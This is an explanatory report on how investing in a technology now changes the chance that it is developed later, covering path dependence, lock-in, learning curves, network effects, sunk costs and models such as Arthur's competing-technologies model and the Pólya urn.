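# How Developing a Technology Now Changes the Chance That It Is Developed Later

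## What does it mean for a technology to be locked in?

Investing in a technology can change which technologies people work on later, because it leaves behind skills, equipment and habits that suit that technology better than its rivals. Economists and historians study this influence as path dependence and lock-in.

Suppose a government can pay for one of two power station designs, A or B, this decade, and another government will choose again in twenty years. If the first government picks A, the second will find engineers trained on A, factories that make parts for A, and perhaps a grid laid out around it. The second government may still pick B. The rest of this report is about how much less likely the first choice makes that, and for how long.

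### The basic terms

Development here means the research and engineering that create or improve a technology. Adoption means people taking it up, and deployment means putting it into operation. One can happen without the others. For example, August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented a new typewriter keyboard in 1932. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, by the economic historian Paul David (1985), recounts that its devotees went on to hold most of the world's records for fast typing, but hardly anyone else adopted it.

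An alternative is another technology that could serve the same purpose and competes for the same money, people or users. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, the economist W. Brian Arthur (1983) defined two technologies as competing if adopting one tends to displace or rule out adopting the other, even if nobody is promoting either. By that definition, the steam engine, the electric motor and the petrol engine were alternatives for powering cars in the 1890s.

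Dependence means that people, institutions or other technologies rely on a technology, so it is hard to give up. Adoption does not always lead to dependence. Steam cars came in dozens of forms in 1904, according to Arthur, but motoring continued without them.

Dependence can also be brief. A factory may keep an obsolete machine it has already paid for because running it costs less than buying and running a new one. In a survey of the field, the economic historian Douglas Puffert calls this the most trivial form of path dependence, since it lasts only as long as the machine does. The owner can then buy whatever replacement is best, if it does not have to be compatible with anything else.

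A process is path dependent in the strict sense if its later outcomes depend on the events along the way, and not only on the underlying conditions. A country can depend heavily on a technology without path dependence. For a mountainous country that gets most of its electricity from dams, losing them would be a disaster, but its rivers would probably have led it to hydropower after almost any sequence of events. An early lead in hydropower also does not reinforce itself, because good sites are few and each further dam costs more. Arthur, in *Increasing Returns*, gives the example of Norway, where these rising costs lead hydropower to share the market with petroleum.

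Railway gauge is the distance between the rails. George Stephenson took a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches from a coal tramway near Newcastle where he had worked, and used it for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830 and became a model for others. His rivals for that contract had proposed 5 feet 6 inches. Puffert argues that if they had won, railways around the world might look quite different today.

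Even so, people can sometimes reverse an outcome that history has shaped. By the 1870s six gauges were in wide use in North America, largely because early builders had served local needs and had not foreseen long-distance traffic. When that traffic grew, the railway companies moved quickly to a common standard. (The standard they settled on was itself one of the earliest gauges, so they got rid of the diversity without getting rid of the history.)

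Lock-in is a strong form of path dependence in which leaving the established technology has become very costly or unlikely. Spain's railway gauge, which differs from France's, is an example. The mismatch has become more expensive as the Spanish economy has integrated with the rest of the European Union, but an estimated conversion cost of $5 billion has prevented any change.

### The effect as a difference between two chances

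The effect of investing in a technology now is the chance that someone develops it later if we invest, minus the chance if we don't. Suppose one government chooses between designs A and B, and a later government has a 70% chance of funding further work on A if the first chose A, and a 40% chance if it chose B. Choosing A over B then raises the chance of later funding for A by 30 percentage points.

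Only the difference between the two probabilities matters. If they were 95% and 94%, the second government would almost certainly continue with A, but the first government's decision would have made almost no difference. The effect also depends on what "if we do not" means. If the first government had funded neither design, the later chance of A might have been 55%. Compared with that baseline, funding A raises the chance by 15 percentage points. The other 15 points in the comparison with B come from the help that B would have received.

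An effect of this kind may fade or last. Suppose each government after the first chooses A with a probability of 70% if the one before it chose A, and 40% if the one before it chose B. If the first government chooses A rather than B, the chance that the second chooses A rises by 30 percentage points. The increase is 9 points for the third government and less than 3 for the fourth. Over time, the chance of A settles at about 57%, whichever design came first.

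Suppose we add a rule that nobody switches again once two governments in a row have chosen the same design. The chance that A wins for good is then about 80% if the first government chose A and about 32% if it chose B, a permanent gap of 48 points.

David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, used the contrast between these two cases to define path dependence exactly. A process is path dependent if the probabilities of its long-run outcomes depend on its own history. If those probabilities are the same whatever happened early on, the process is ergodic, a term from probability theory. The case without the extra rule is ergodic, so it is not path dependent in David's strict sense, although the first choice plainly affected the second government.

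Many people use the term more loosely. The *Annex I Glossary* of the IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, applies it whenever earlier decisions or events constrain what people can do later. This looser sense is adequate for planning twenty years ahead, but over centuries the strict sense matters a great deal, because an effect that shrinks by two thirds or more with each new decision is soon negligible.

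David described lock-in in the same terms, as a system's entry into a "trapping region" around a stable state. Once inside, the system leaves only if something from outside changes the situation, not through the ordinary decisions made within it. In the example, the system enters this region when a second government repeats the first one's choice. David's own example of an exit is the American telephone industry, where microwave transmission arrived in the 1950s, undermined the established system of regulation, and eventually led to the break-up of AT&T.

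Real cases seldom have such a clear boundary. Goldstein, Neimark and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking “lock-in” and path dependency*, reviewed how a range of disciplines use the idea and concluded that situations fall along a spectrum and can move along it. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay about the very long-run future, raises another problem with treating lock-in as a state that nobody can leave. Those in power may be able to change course but never do so. That is a good reason to count a change as blocked when it is very unlikely, even if it would be easy.

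The essay favors the definition given by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman in *AGI and lock-in*. A feature of the world becomes locked in at a given time if its long-run form was notably uncertain before then and far fewer possibilities have any real probability afterwards. The definition sets no threshold for "notably", and Forethought accepts that no sharp line separates lock-in from other path dependence.

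### Whether, when and which

An investment may change whether anyone ever develops a technology, when someone does, or which of several competing designs they develop. The table gives invented figures for each. The first number in each cell is the chance if the government funds A now, and the second is the chance if it does not.

| What the funding changes | A within 20 years | A within 200 years | A or B within 200 years |
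|---|---|---|---|
| Whether anyone develops A (B never works) | 50% / 5% | 60% / 10% | 60% / 10% |
| When someone develops A | 90% / 20% | 99% / 99% | 99% / 99% |
| Which design people develop | 80% / 30% | 80% / 30% | 99% / 99% |

The first column shows a large effect in all three rows, but where the funding changes only the date, the effect is gone by the end of the longer period. Where the funding changes the design, the effect on A lasts, but people get their power stations either way, so the funding matters only to the extent that A is better or worse than B. A claim that an investment made a technology "more likely" is therefore not very informative unless it includes a date and a description of the technology.

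Whether a technology is locked in can depend on how specifically it is described. Christopher Latham Sholes, whose machine led to the modern keyboard, was by David's count the fifty-second man to invent the typewriter. With so many inventors at work, the world would very probably have had typewriters without him, perhaps a few years later. The arrangement of the keys was much less settled, so his work made a large difference to which kind of typewriter the world had.

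Changing when a technology is developed can also change which design people use. If funding brings design A forward by ten years, and people build their training and equipment around it in that time, design B may have no users when it arrives. The earlier date would not have this effect if B still came first, or if the two designs did not compete.

### Lock-in need not be bad

Arthur imagines an island where cars have just arrived and drivers may use either side of the road. Nobody has a preference at first, but each side becomes more attractive as more drivers use it. Once one side gets far enough ahead by chance, everyone joins it, and small inducements to individual drivers would not get them to switch back. The island is then locked in to that side. This does no harm if the two sides are equally good, but if one is worse, drivers could become locked in to it just as firmly.

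David points out that, in general, a system can lock in to the best available state, to one that is as good as any other, or to one that everybody would rather have avoided. If design A is the better power station, a first government that makes its successors likely to keep A has helped them. Even then, lock-in has a drawback, since A may stop being the better design when conditions change.

It may be right to keep an established technology even when it is the worse one. Suppose a country uses A, B would be worth $10 billion more to it, and switching now would cost $15 billion. The country should stay with A. Puffert reports that many railway engineers would choose a broader gauge than the standard one if they were starting afresh, but do not think the gain would repay the cost of conversion. The original choice may still have done harm. As David argues, an earlier decision often created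 the cost of getting out of a bad position, and people choosing at the start might have avoided that cost. To do so, they would have needed some idea of what was coming, which the early railway builders mostly lacked.

Lock-in may also benefit some people and harm others. Goldstein and colleagues give the example of palm oil, where a global production system suits large agricultural firms, but smallholders who were pressed into selling their land can be left with no way to go back.

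### Where the idea came from

Alfred Marshall wrote in 1890 that if several firms compete and each gains an advantage as it grows, the market goes to whichever first gets a good start, and he could not say which that would be. In the early 1980s Arthur treated the growth of such a market as a random process, in which small early events can determine the outcome. Four leading journals rejected his paper on this over six years before the *Economic Journal* published it in 1989. It now has over 13,000 citations, according to Page in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*.

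David came to the idea from economic history. Puffert traces David's approach to an older literature, going back to Thorstein Veblen in 1915, about equipment that people cannot replace piece by piece because each part has to fit the rest. Arthur worked from an analogy with positive feedback in the natural sciences. David's short 1985 article on the typewriter keyboard gave the field its most famous example and started its longest dispute. In that dispute, Liebowitz and Margolis asked in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* whether markets really persist in errors that people know about and could correct.

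The idea then spread beyond consumer products. In *Understanding carbon lock-in*, Unruh (2000) argued that industrial economies had become locked in to fossil fuels because technologies and institutions had developed together. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025), an expert assessment for the German Informatics Society, lists path dependence among the mechanisms that amplify AI's environmental harm.

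People concerned with the long-run future took up the idea of lock-in to answer a common objection to their efforts. The objection is that, apart from preventing human extinction, anything we do now will have effects that "wash out", as the first government's choice does in the case without the extra rule. Forethought therefore looks for effects that could easily have gone otherwise, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that predictably make the future better or worse. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that could do any work a human mind can do, would make such effects feasible, because institutions run by it could pursue a fixed set of goals for millions of years. They think this would be dangerous if the goals were badly chosen, but that it might also be a way to preserve liberal democracy.

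Their claim is about what would be possible, and they say little about how likely it is. The claim also concerns values and institutions more than the choice between two designs of the same thing. The railway gauge, one of the economists' longest-lived examples, has lasted about two centuries.

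## How does investment now favour the same technology later?

An investment in a technology can leave behind skills, equipment and habits, as well as cheaper production methods, supportive rules and an expectation of further investment. As a result, the technology becomes more attractive the more people have used it, an effect economists call increasing returns to adoption.

### Learning by doing

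People who make the same thing many times find cheaper ways to make it. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright described a regular pattern in the cost of building aeroplanes. Under what economists now call Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative output, meaning all the units produced so far. That percentage is the learning rate. As a formula, the nth unit costs

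C × n^(−α)

where C is the cost of the first unit and the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−α). A learning rate of 20% gives an α of about 0.32. The vast majority of learning rates lie between 5% and 40%, according to a survey cited by Way, Lafond and colleagues (2018), in *Wright meets Markowitz*. Minerals and fossil fuels are exceptions, since their costs have hardly fallen over the long run.

Suppose power station designs A and B both have a learning rate of 20%, but the first station costs $120 million with design A and $100 million with design B.

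| Stations built so far | Cost of the latest, design A | Cost of the latest, design B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $120 million | $100 million |
| 2 | $96 million | $80 million |
| 4 | $77 million | $64 million |
| 8 | $61 million | $51 million |
| 16 | $49 million | $41 million |

If the first government builds eight stations of design A, the second can build a ninth for about $59 million. Its first station of design B would cost $100 million, even though B is a sixth cheaper than A when the same number of each has been built.

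The second government could pay for B to catch up. The first ten stations of B would cost about $107 million more in total than ten further stations of A. From the eleventh on, each station of B would cost less than the corresponding station of A, but the savings would not cover the extra $107 million until about the 44th station, even ignoring interest. Switching to B therefore makes sense for a country that needs a hundred more stations, but not for one that needs only twenty.

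Such a lead can grow through what *FTT:Power* (2012), which models the world's power sector, calls an "avalanche effect", in which more sales of a technology bring more learning, and so more sales, once it becomes competitive. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) explains that aircraft makers have a further reason to sell cheaply at first, since each sale speeds up the maker's own learning and may also deprive a rival of experience.

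All this assumes that experience causes the fall in cost, which a learning curve alone cannot establish. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) points out that research spending often grows alongside production, and that a simple curve credits the results of that research to learning by doing. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) shows that when output grows steadily, the effect of cumulative output is also hard to separate from the effect of time. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022), in *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, separated the two using American production figures from the Second World War, and found that experience and general technical progress mattered about equally. General progress would lower the cost of B too, even if nobody built it, so A's real lead may be smaller than the one in the table.

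### Specialised knowledge

Skill with one technology can make people reluctant to switch to another. *Learning by Doing and the Choice of Technology* (Jovanovic and Nyarko, 1996) models a worker who loses some of that skill by switching, and loses more if the technological leap is bigger.

In each period the worker chooses a setting, such as the temperature of a furnace, and produces more the closer it is to the best one. The best setting varies around an average that the worker does not know. The worker learns more about that average by using the technology, so output rises, but only up to a limit. A newer technology is more productive for a worker who knows it equally well, but its best setting is different, and knowledge of the old technology only partly helps the worker find it.

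Suppose the newer technology is 20% more productive for the same level of knowledge, and let x stand for the worker's uncertainty about the current one (strictly, the variance of the worker's estimate). With some convenient figures for the rest, expected output is

- 0.8 − x if the worker stays
- 1.2 × (0.64 − 0.5x) if the worker switches

The 0.64 is lower than the 0.8 because even someone who knows the old technology perfectly has something to learn about the new one. An expert, with x at zero, stays with the old technology because switching would reduce output from 0.80 to 0.77. A novice, with x at 0.4, switches because the new technology produces 0.53 rather than 0.40. If a still newer technology is available each time, the novice then produces 0.83 and later 1.01, while the expert remains at 0.80 permanently.

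An earlier version of the paper, *The Bayesian Foundations of Learning by Doing* (1994), shows that experts gain more from switching than novices do if enough of their knowledge carries over to the new technology. It suggests computer chips as a likely case, because each generation builds on the last.

The expert in the example also looks no further than the next period. Giving up 4% of output once to get technologies that keep improving would be worthwhile for almost anyone who planned ahead. In *Learning-by-Doing and the Choice of Technology*, Karp and Lee (2000) found that firms that plan ahead upgrade in more situations and that, if all the firms are patient enough, novices never overtake experts. Specialised skill should therefore hold people back most when they are judged on short-term results or will not be around to enjoy the gains. New entrants have no old skill to protect. Karp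 and Lee mention industries in post-war Europe and Japan that rebuilt with the latest technology and eventually overtook established competitors elsewhere.

### Networks, standards and infrastructure

A telephone is more useful when more people have one. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, calls this a direct network effect. An indirect network effect works through a related market. For example, a computer's owner gains when others buy the same type, because more people then write software for it. Typewriters showed a similar effect. By David's account, as Puffert summarises it, typing schools and manuals first taught eight-finger typing for the QWERTY keyboard. Offices bought QWERTY machines because typists trained on them were available, and those purchases gave new typists a reason to learn QWERTY.

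A standard can outlast all the equipment that uses it. Railways still use a track gauge from the early nineteenth century, although none of the equipment built for it then is still in service. Track and wheels wear out at different times, and each replacement has to fit what is still there. A railway also benefits from sharing a gauge with its neighbours, so new lines have nearly always adopted the gauge of the lines they connect to, even when their engineers preferred another.

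Infrastructure favours a technology to the extent that other technologies cannot use that infrastructure. A pipeline or a petrol station is of little use without oil. A power grid may be as useful to design B as to design A, and if so, building it for A does not disadvantage B.

In markets with network effects, the preferences of the earliest users count for more than those of later ones, because later users have to take the existing network into account. Compatibility weakens this advantage because people can buy a newcomer's product without losing access to the established network. Klemperer notes that large firms may prefer incompatibility for this reason. A dominant firm may also weaken its own position. If its customers find it hard or expensive to switch and it must charge everyone the same price, it earns more by charging existing customers a high price than by competing for new ones,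 so a rival can enter at a lower price. Klemperer calls this the "fat-cat" effect.

### Sunk costs

A decision about what to do next should take into account the equipment already bought, because it makes continuing cheaper, but not the unrecoverable money spent on it.

Suppose a station of design A costs $45 million a year over its life, made up of $15 million for construction and $30 million for running it, and a station of design B costs $40 million a year in all. A government with no stations should build B. A government that already has a station of design A should keep it, because running it costs $30 million a year and a new station would cost $40 million. This is true however much the old station cost to build. If running A cost $42 million a year, the government should replace it, even if the station had opened the week before. People are often reluctant to "waste" the first station,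 which would favour A still further, but it would be a mistake to keep the station for that reason.

The effect is strongest for technologies that are expensive to build and cheap to run. *Assessing carbon lock-in* (Erickson, 2015) associates this combination with systems that emit a lot of carbon dioxide. Coal-fired power stations can run for more than fifty years, and getting owners to replace them early can take a carbon tax of up to $100 a tonne, according to an assessment reported in *Carbon Lock-In* (Seto, Davis and colleagues, 2016). For petrol and diesel vehicles, the figure is over $1,000.

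The advantage can end before the equipment wears out, if the alternative becomes cheap enough or the old plant becomes expensive to maintain.

### Interests and institutions

Some of the people who earn their living from a technology will defend it. Suppose switching from A to B would save ten million electricity customers $1 a year each and cost a thousand people in A's industry $5,000 a year each. The customers would gain twice as much as the industry would lose, but few of them would campaign over $1 a year. The people who would work on B have even less influence, since many of them don't yet know that they would.

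A technology's defenders need not own it. Seto and colleagues point out that the owners of pipelines, refineries and petrol stations have strong reasons to support policies that keep fossil fuels in use, because their assets have no other good use. In a *Q&A* (2015) for the Stockholm Environment Institute, Davis says that more investment in long-lived fossil fuel assets means stronger institutions behind them and more resistance to change.

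Institutions can also favour a technology without anybody lobbying. A regulator that has spent twenty years licensing design A knows which questions to ask about it, and its rules may require tests that make no sense for design B. Habits of thought may form even before much equipment exists. Cairns (2014) reviewed the debate over climate geoengineering, the deliberate, large-scale alteration of the climate, and reported that some researchers thought the way academics and officials framed the subject already showed signs of lock-in.

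Outside shocks can weaken an entrenched industry. SEI's *Breaking the habit of fossil fueled development* gives the 1973 oil embargo, natural disasters and large social movements as examples. Governments cannot count on such events, but they can have alternatives ready when one happens.

### Expectations

An engineer choosing what to study, a manufacturer choosing which parts to make and a bank choosing which projects to finance all care about what the others will do. If they all expect design A to win, each has a reason to back it, and it wins. If they had expected design B to win, B could have won instead. Klemperer observes that buyers may all settle on a low-quality product because each expects the others to choose it, perhaps only because its maker was successful in the past.

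An early investment can create such expectations simply by being visible. *Integrated assessment modelling as a positive science* (Mercure, Lam and colleagues, 2017) models car buyers who compare only some of the vehicles on the market and are more likely to consider those that many others already drive. Popular types are also easier to find, because manufacturers expand production as demand grows. The paper adds that these two influences are hard to tell apart in practice.

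Forecasts may have a similar influence. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) includes learning in its method for projecting the cost of later fusion plants. This is reasonable, since later plants probably would be cheaper. However, the projected saving depends on somebody paying for the earlier plants, and a favourable projection makes investment in those plants more likely.

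Expectations are easier to change than a railway gauge, because no track has to be replaced. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that the owner of a better technology can sell it below cost at first, attract the early users and recover the money later. This can work only if the technology has an owner who can see that it is better. Puffert replies that people often lack this foresight when a technology is new.

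### How dependence builds up

Cars show how several of these mechanisms can combine. Manufacturers learned to make petrol engines cheaply and mechanics learned to repair them. Petrol stations made the cars more useful, and more cars made it worth opening more petrol stations. Towns spread out, and people bought houses too far from work to walk. Seto and colleagues note that buildings and city layouts then fix, for decades, how people travel and how far.

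By that stage, removing one support may not be enough to displace the technology. A cheaper alternative still needs places to refuel, and a government that pays for them may face opposition from the industries the alternative threatens. Seto and colleagues go further, claiming that efforts to break one type of lock-in strengthen the other types or provoke offsetting resistance in them. This may not always hold, because an alternative can also gain political support as it gets cheaper.

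People may also depend more on what a technology does than on the technology itself. A family in a distant suburb needs a car, but the car can be electric, although petrol stations do depend on petrol. Early investment in petrol cars therefore made people more dependent on cars than on petrol engines. An alternative that fits the way people already live is much easier to adopt than one that would require them to move house.

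Countries can also come to depend on a technology because stopping it would do harm. If a country cooled the planet by reflecting sunlight while greenhouse gases continued to build up, a sudden halt would quickly bring back the suppressed warming. Researchers call this the termination effect, and Cairns lists it among the reasons people worry about geoengineering becoming irreversible. The effect would apply even if the technology had no network, lobby or cost advantage.

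### What works against the effect

Learning has diminishing returns. In the power station example, the first 20% saving takes only one more station, but after 64 stations the next 20% takes 64 more. Further investment in a mature technology therefore does little to lower its later cost. Skill may also stop accumulating. In the model from *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026), performance levels off when people forget as fast as they master new things.

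Doubling the output of a young alternative, by contrast, costs little. *The structure of technological learning* (Atouife and Jenkins, 2026) studied two types of electrolyser, a machine that uses electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. The world had about 24 gigawatts of electrolysers, nearly all of the older alkaline type, and only about 1 gigawatt of the newer membrane type. If the newer type's cost falls only with its own production, halving the cost of its core component from $600 to $300 per kilowatt would take about $3 billion of purchases, at a learning rate of 20%. If its cost falls with the combined production of both types, the same reduction would take about $60 billion, because the starting total is so much larger. However, if each type's cost depends only on its own production, the newer type will not get cheaper unless somebody buys it.

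Investing in one technology can also produce knowledge that helps its alternatives. Atouife and Jenkins expect only some of what manufacturers learn from one type of electrolyser to help with the other, because the two use different materials and production methods. The rest of a hydrogen plant, including construction, accounts for most of the cost, and they assume that lessons from this part apply to both types. Investing in alkaline plants might therefore make membrane plants cheaper too. When two technologies share nearly all the relevant knowledge, investing in one may make both more likely to be developed later and do little to favour either.

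Early investment may also set a technology back. In some cases, nuclear reactors have become more expensive as experience has grown, although Atouife and Jenkins note that South Korea seems to have avoided this. A first project that runs late and over budget can lower expectations for the technology, drive away the people who were learning to build it and give its opponents an example to cite for years. Waiting for a better first design would then have been wiser. Good technologies can be set back too. Way and colleagues cite a model by Cowan in which a planner who experiments optimally can still permanently abandon the better of two technologies because its early results happened to be poor.

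## How far can one early investment shift the odds?

In simple models of competing technologies, a single early purchase can change a technology's chance of winning the market by anywhere from almost nothing to nearly forty percentage points. The effect depends mostly on how strongly each purchase influences later buyers and on how many people have already bought.

### Arthur's model

Arthur imagined a large number of buyers who each own an outdated machine. When the machine wears out, its owner must immediately replace it with technology A or technology B, and keep the replacement for good. Half the buyers (type R) naturally prefer A, and the other half (type S) prefer B. For both types, a technology also becomes more valuable the more it has been used, for example because its makers have improved it.

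If nA and nB are the numbers of people who have already bought each technology, the payoffs are

| | Technology A | Technology B |
|---|---|---|
| R buyer | aR + r × nA | bR + r × nB |
| S buyer | aS + s × nA | bS + s × nB |

Here aR is larger than bR, and bS is larger than aS. The numbers r and s are how much each earlier purchase of a technology adds to its value for the next buyer.

The buyers know these payoffs and make no mistakes. Only the order in which they arrive is random, and it depends on whose machine wears out first. To an observer who knows everything except when the machines will wear out, the next buyer is equally likely to be an R or an S.

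An R buyer buys B instead of A when bR + r × nB exceeds aR + r × nA, or equivalently when B's lead exceeds (aR − bR)/r. Likewise, an S buyer buys A instead of B when A's lead exceeds (bS − aS)/s.

In the example of the two power station designs, coastal towns are the R buyers and inland towns are the S buyers. Each town gets $9.5 million more from the design that suits it, which is A for coastal towns and B for inland towns. Each station already built makes the next one of that design worth $1 million more. If A is nine stations ahead, an inland town still builds B, because $9.5 million is more than $9 million. If A is ten ahead, the inland town builds A, and so does every town after it, so A's lead keeps growing. The same happens in reverse if B gets ten ahead.

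### A random walk between two barriers

Until one design is ten ahead, coastal towns build A and inland towns build B, so each new town is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead by one. Mathematicians call this a random walk. Leads of +10 and −10 are absorbing barriers, meaning the walk stops being random once it reaches either of them. With enough towns, it will eventually reach one.

Let p(d) be the chance that A wins when its lead is d. The next town will make the lead d + 1 or d − 1, so p(d) is halfway between p(d + 1) and p(d − 1). The chance must therefore rise by the same amount with every step. It is 0 at −10 and 1 at +10, which is twenty steps away, so

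p(d) = (d + 10)/20

From an even start, A has a 50% chance. If a government pays for one extra station of A before the towns start choosing, the chance rises to 55%, and if it pays for five, it rises to 75%. Paying for one station of A rather than one of B raises A's chance by ten points, from 45% to 55%.

If each station added only about a tenth as much to the value of the next, the barriers would be roughly 100 stations away on either side. One extra station of A would then raise A's chance from 50% to 50.5%. In general, the increase equals the number of purchases the investment adds, divided by the distance between the barriers. The contest also lasts longer when the barriers are farther apart. From an even start, the walk takes 100 purchases on average to reach a barrier 10 purchases away and 10,000 to reach one 100 away.

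The barriers can be at different distances. If inland towns preferred B by only $4.5 million, they would switch to A once A was five ahead, and A's chance from an even start would be 10/15, or 67%. The group with the weaker preference is more likely to end up with the technology the other group prefers.

One type of buyer may also be more common than the other. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a mathematical note, gives the chance in this case. If q is the number of inland towns for each coastal one, and the barriers are at 10, A wins with probability

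(1 − q^(d + 10))/(1 − q^20)

If 55% of towns are coastal, A has an 88% chance of winning from an even start, and an extra station adds about 2.5 percentage points. With barriers at 100, B's chance of winning is about two in a billion, so an extra station for A makes no practical difference. A modest difference in what buyers want can therefore outweigh early events almost completely if the feedback is weak.

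### Early and late pushes

In the equal case with barriers at 10, an extra station raises a technology's chance of winning by five percentage points, whatever the lead and however many purchases have been made, as long as the contest is still open. The chance that it is still open after 100 purchases is only about 37%, so a plan made at the start to pay for an extra station at that stage raises the chance of winning by about two points.

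A small investment does little once the lead has passed a barrier. When A first gets 10 stations ahead, one extra station of B would make it possible for later towns to choose B again. Twenty towns later, A is 30 ahead, and it would take 21 extra stations of B to do the same. Building only 20 would cost nearly as much but would not change any later town's choice.

Subsidies also do more when they start early. Suppose the government offers $2 million towards every station of A from the beginning. Inland towns then switch to A when it is eight ahead, coastal towns switch to B only when it is twelve ahead, and A's chance rises to 60%. If the government instead prefers B and waits until A is 30 ahead, it must offer more than $20.5 million to persuade even an inland town to build B, and that amount rises by $1 million with each further town that builds A.

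Arthur concluded that timing is all-important under increasing returns, and that a government with a clear favourite should support it from the outset. He also thought it would be hard to keep two competing technologies in use by subsidising whichever was behind, because a small subsidy would not revive the weaker one and a large one could drive out the leader.

### Constant and diminishing returns

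Arthur compared these results with cases where past use makes a technology no more attractive, or makes it less attractive, as with hydropower once the best sites are taken. The table uses the same figures as before, but changes the $1 million to zero or to a loss.

| Effect of each station on the next of its design | A's lead | A's long-run share | Lasting effect of one extra early station of A |
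|---|---|---|---|
| None (constant returns) | Wanders without limit | 50% | None on the share |
| $1 million less value (diminishing returns) | Stays between −10 and +10 | 50% | None on the share |
| $1 million more value (increasing returns) | Reaches a barrier, then keeps growing | 0% or 100% | Five points on A's chance of winning |

With diminishing returns, every town builds B once A is ten ahead, so A's lead shrinks again. With constant returns, nothing limits the lead, but it becomes small compared with the market. After 10,000 stations, one design will typically be about 100 ahead, giving it a share of about 50.5%. In both cases the market is ergodic, in David's sense, because its long-run shares do not depend on the order in which towns arrive.

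### The Pólya urn

In Arthur's two-type model, past purchases don't influence anyone's choice until the lead reaches a barrier. *Rethinking Lock-in and Locking* (Roedenbeck and Nothnagel, 2008) objects that in reality increasing returns affect choices both before and after lock-in. In the Pólya urn, an older model, past draws affect the odds of every later draw. Mathematicians have studied it for more than a century (Mailler, 2023, *The Enduring Appeal of the Probabilist's Urn*).

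An urn starts with one red ball for technology A and one blue ball for technology B. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. Each new ball represents an adoption, so the chance that the next adopter chooses A equals A's current share of the balls.

On average, a draw does not change red's share. With two red balls and one blue, for example, red's share rises to 3/4 with probability 2/3 and falls to 1/2 with probability 1/3, which averages 2/3. Red's expected final share therefore equals its starting share. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, adding one red ball raises that share from 1/2 to 2/3. If it starts with fifty of each, adding one red ball raises the share from 1/2 to 51/101, or about 50.5%.

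The final share can be far from the expected one. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share between 0% and 100% is equally likely. If it starts with fifty of each, the final share has about a 95% chance of being between 40% and 60%. Roedenbeck and Nothnagel simulated the urn and found that almost any final split was possible at first, but that they could predict it closely after some initial draws.

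Early events matter most in the urn model because each adopter responds to the technologies' shares, and one more ball changes those shares less when the urn is fuller. But buyers in Arthur's model respond to the difference between the technologies' numbers of adopters, and an extra purchase changes that difference by one whether it happens early or late.

Learning by doing is closer to the urn in this respect, because under Wright's law the relative cost of two designs depends on the ratio of the numbers built. Arthur recognised that the lead needed to make buyers switch might grow with the market, and that if the required lead grew fast enough, buyers might never switch.

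### Stronger feedback

A leading product can attract a larger share of new buyers than it has of existing ones. *Large Deviations Theory of Increasing Returns* (2022) models buyers who ask a sample of earlier customers what they own and then buy whatever most of the sample have. If each buyer asks three people and 60% of customers own product A, the next buyer has about a 65% chance of choosing A, which pushes A's share up further. With an unlimited number of buyers, one product is almost certain to end up with the whole market.

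The paper also considers buyers who sometimes do the opposite of what their sample suggests. If they ask three people and do the opposite one time in ten, the market settles with about 85% for one product and 15% for the other, and early events determine which product leads. If they do the opposite one time in five, each product ends up with half the market, whatever happened early on. The threshold is one time in six, so a small difference in buyers' behavior near that point can determine whether early investment has a permanent effect.

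These markets belong to a general class of urn models in which the chance of drawing red can depend in any way on the current share of red. According to *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025), several groups found this model independently, including Arthur and the mathematicians Ermoliev and Kaniovskii, who worked together, in 1983.

In *Time-Dependent Balls and Bins Model with Positive Feedback*, Sidorova (2018) describes a version in which a technology's chance of getting the next adopter is proportional to its number of adopters raised to some power. With a power of two, for example, a technology with twice as many adopters as its rival is four times as likely to get the next one. If the power is greater than one, every new adopter after some point chooses the same technology. If the power is less than one, the shares drift back towards 50% each.

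The next table gives A's chance of ending up with more than half the market if it gets one extra adoption at an otherwise even start. Without the extra adoption, the chance is 50% in every row.

| Model | A's chance with one extra adoption |
|---|---|
| Arthur's model, barriers at 100 | 50.5% |
| Arthur's model, barriers at 10 | 55% |
| Pólya urn, starting from fifty of each | 54% |
| Pólya urn, starting from one of each | 75% |
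| Urn with a power of two, starting from fifty of each | 57% |
| Urn with a power of two, starting from one of each | 88% |

In the Pólya urn that starts with fifty balls for each technology, one extra ball for A raises its chance of being the larger technology by four percentage points but raises its expected share by only half a point. The two technologies often end up close in size, so a slight advantage can change which one is larger without changing its share much. The half point is the more relevant figure for someone who cares how many people use A.

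### Weaker feedback

Arthur's proof that one technology must win assumes an endless supply of buyers. In *Competing Technologies*, Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar (2010) simulated his model with 10,000 buyers. Each buyer's preference was worth 0.6 units and each earlier purchase added 0.01, so once a technology led by more than 60 purchases, every later buyer would choose it. The simulated markets tended towards this lock-in, but some had not reached it when the buyers ran out. When each earlier purchase was worth half as much, lock-in often did not happen.

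The theory of random walks explains the difference. Halving the feedback moves the barriers from 60 to 120 and makes the average contest four times as long, about 14,400 purchases instead of 3,600. After 10,000 purchases, about 4% of markets would still be open with barriers at 60, compared with about 54% at 120.

Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar then made the buyers less sensitive to small advantages. A lead of 60 is obvious among the first 200 purchases, but among 10,000 it is only 0.6% of the market, and buyers might not notice it. When buyers kept to their own preference unless the lead was more than 5% of the market, lock-in disappeared in nine runs out of ten. It also became rare when buyers would give up their preference only for a gain of at least 5%. Arthur's result therefore depends on buyers who react to very small advantages.

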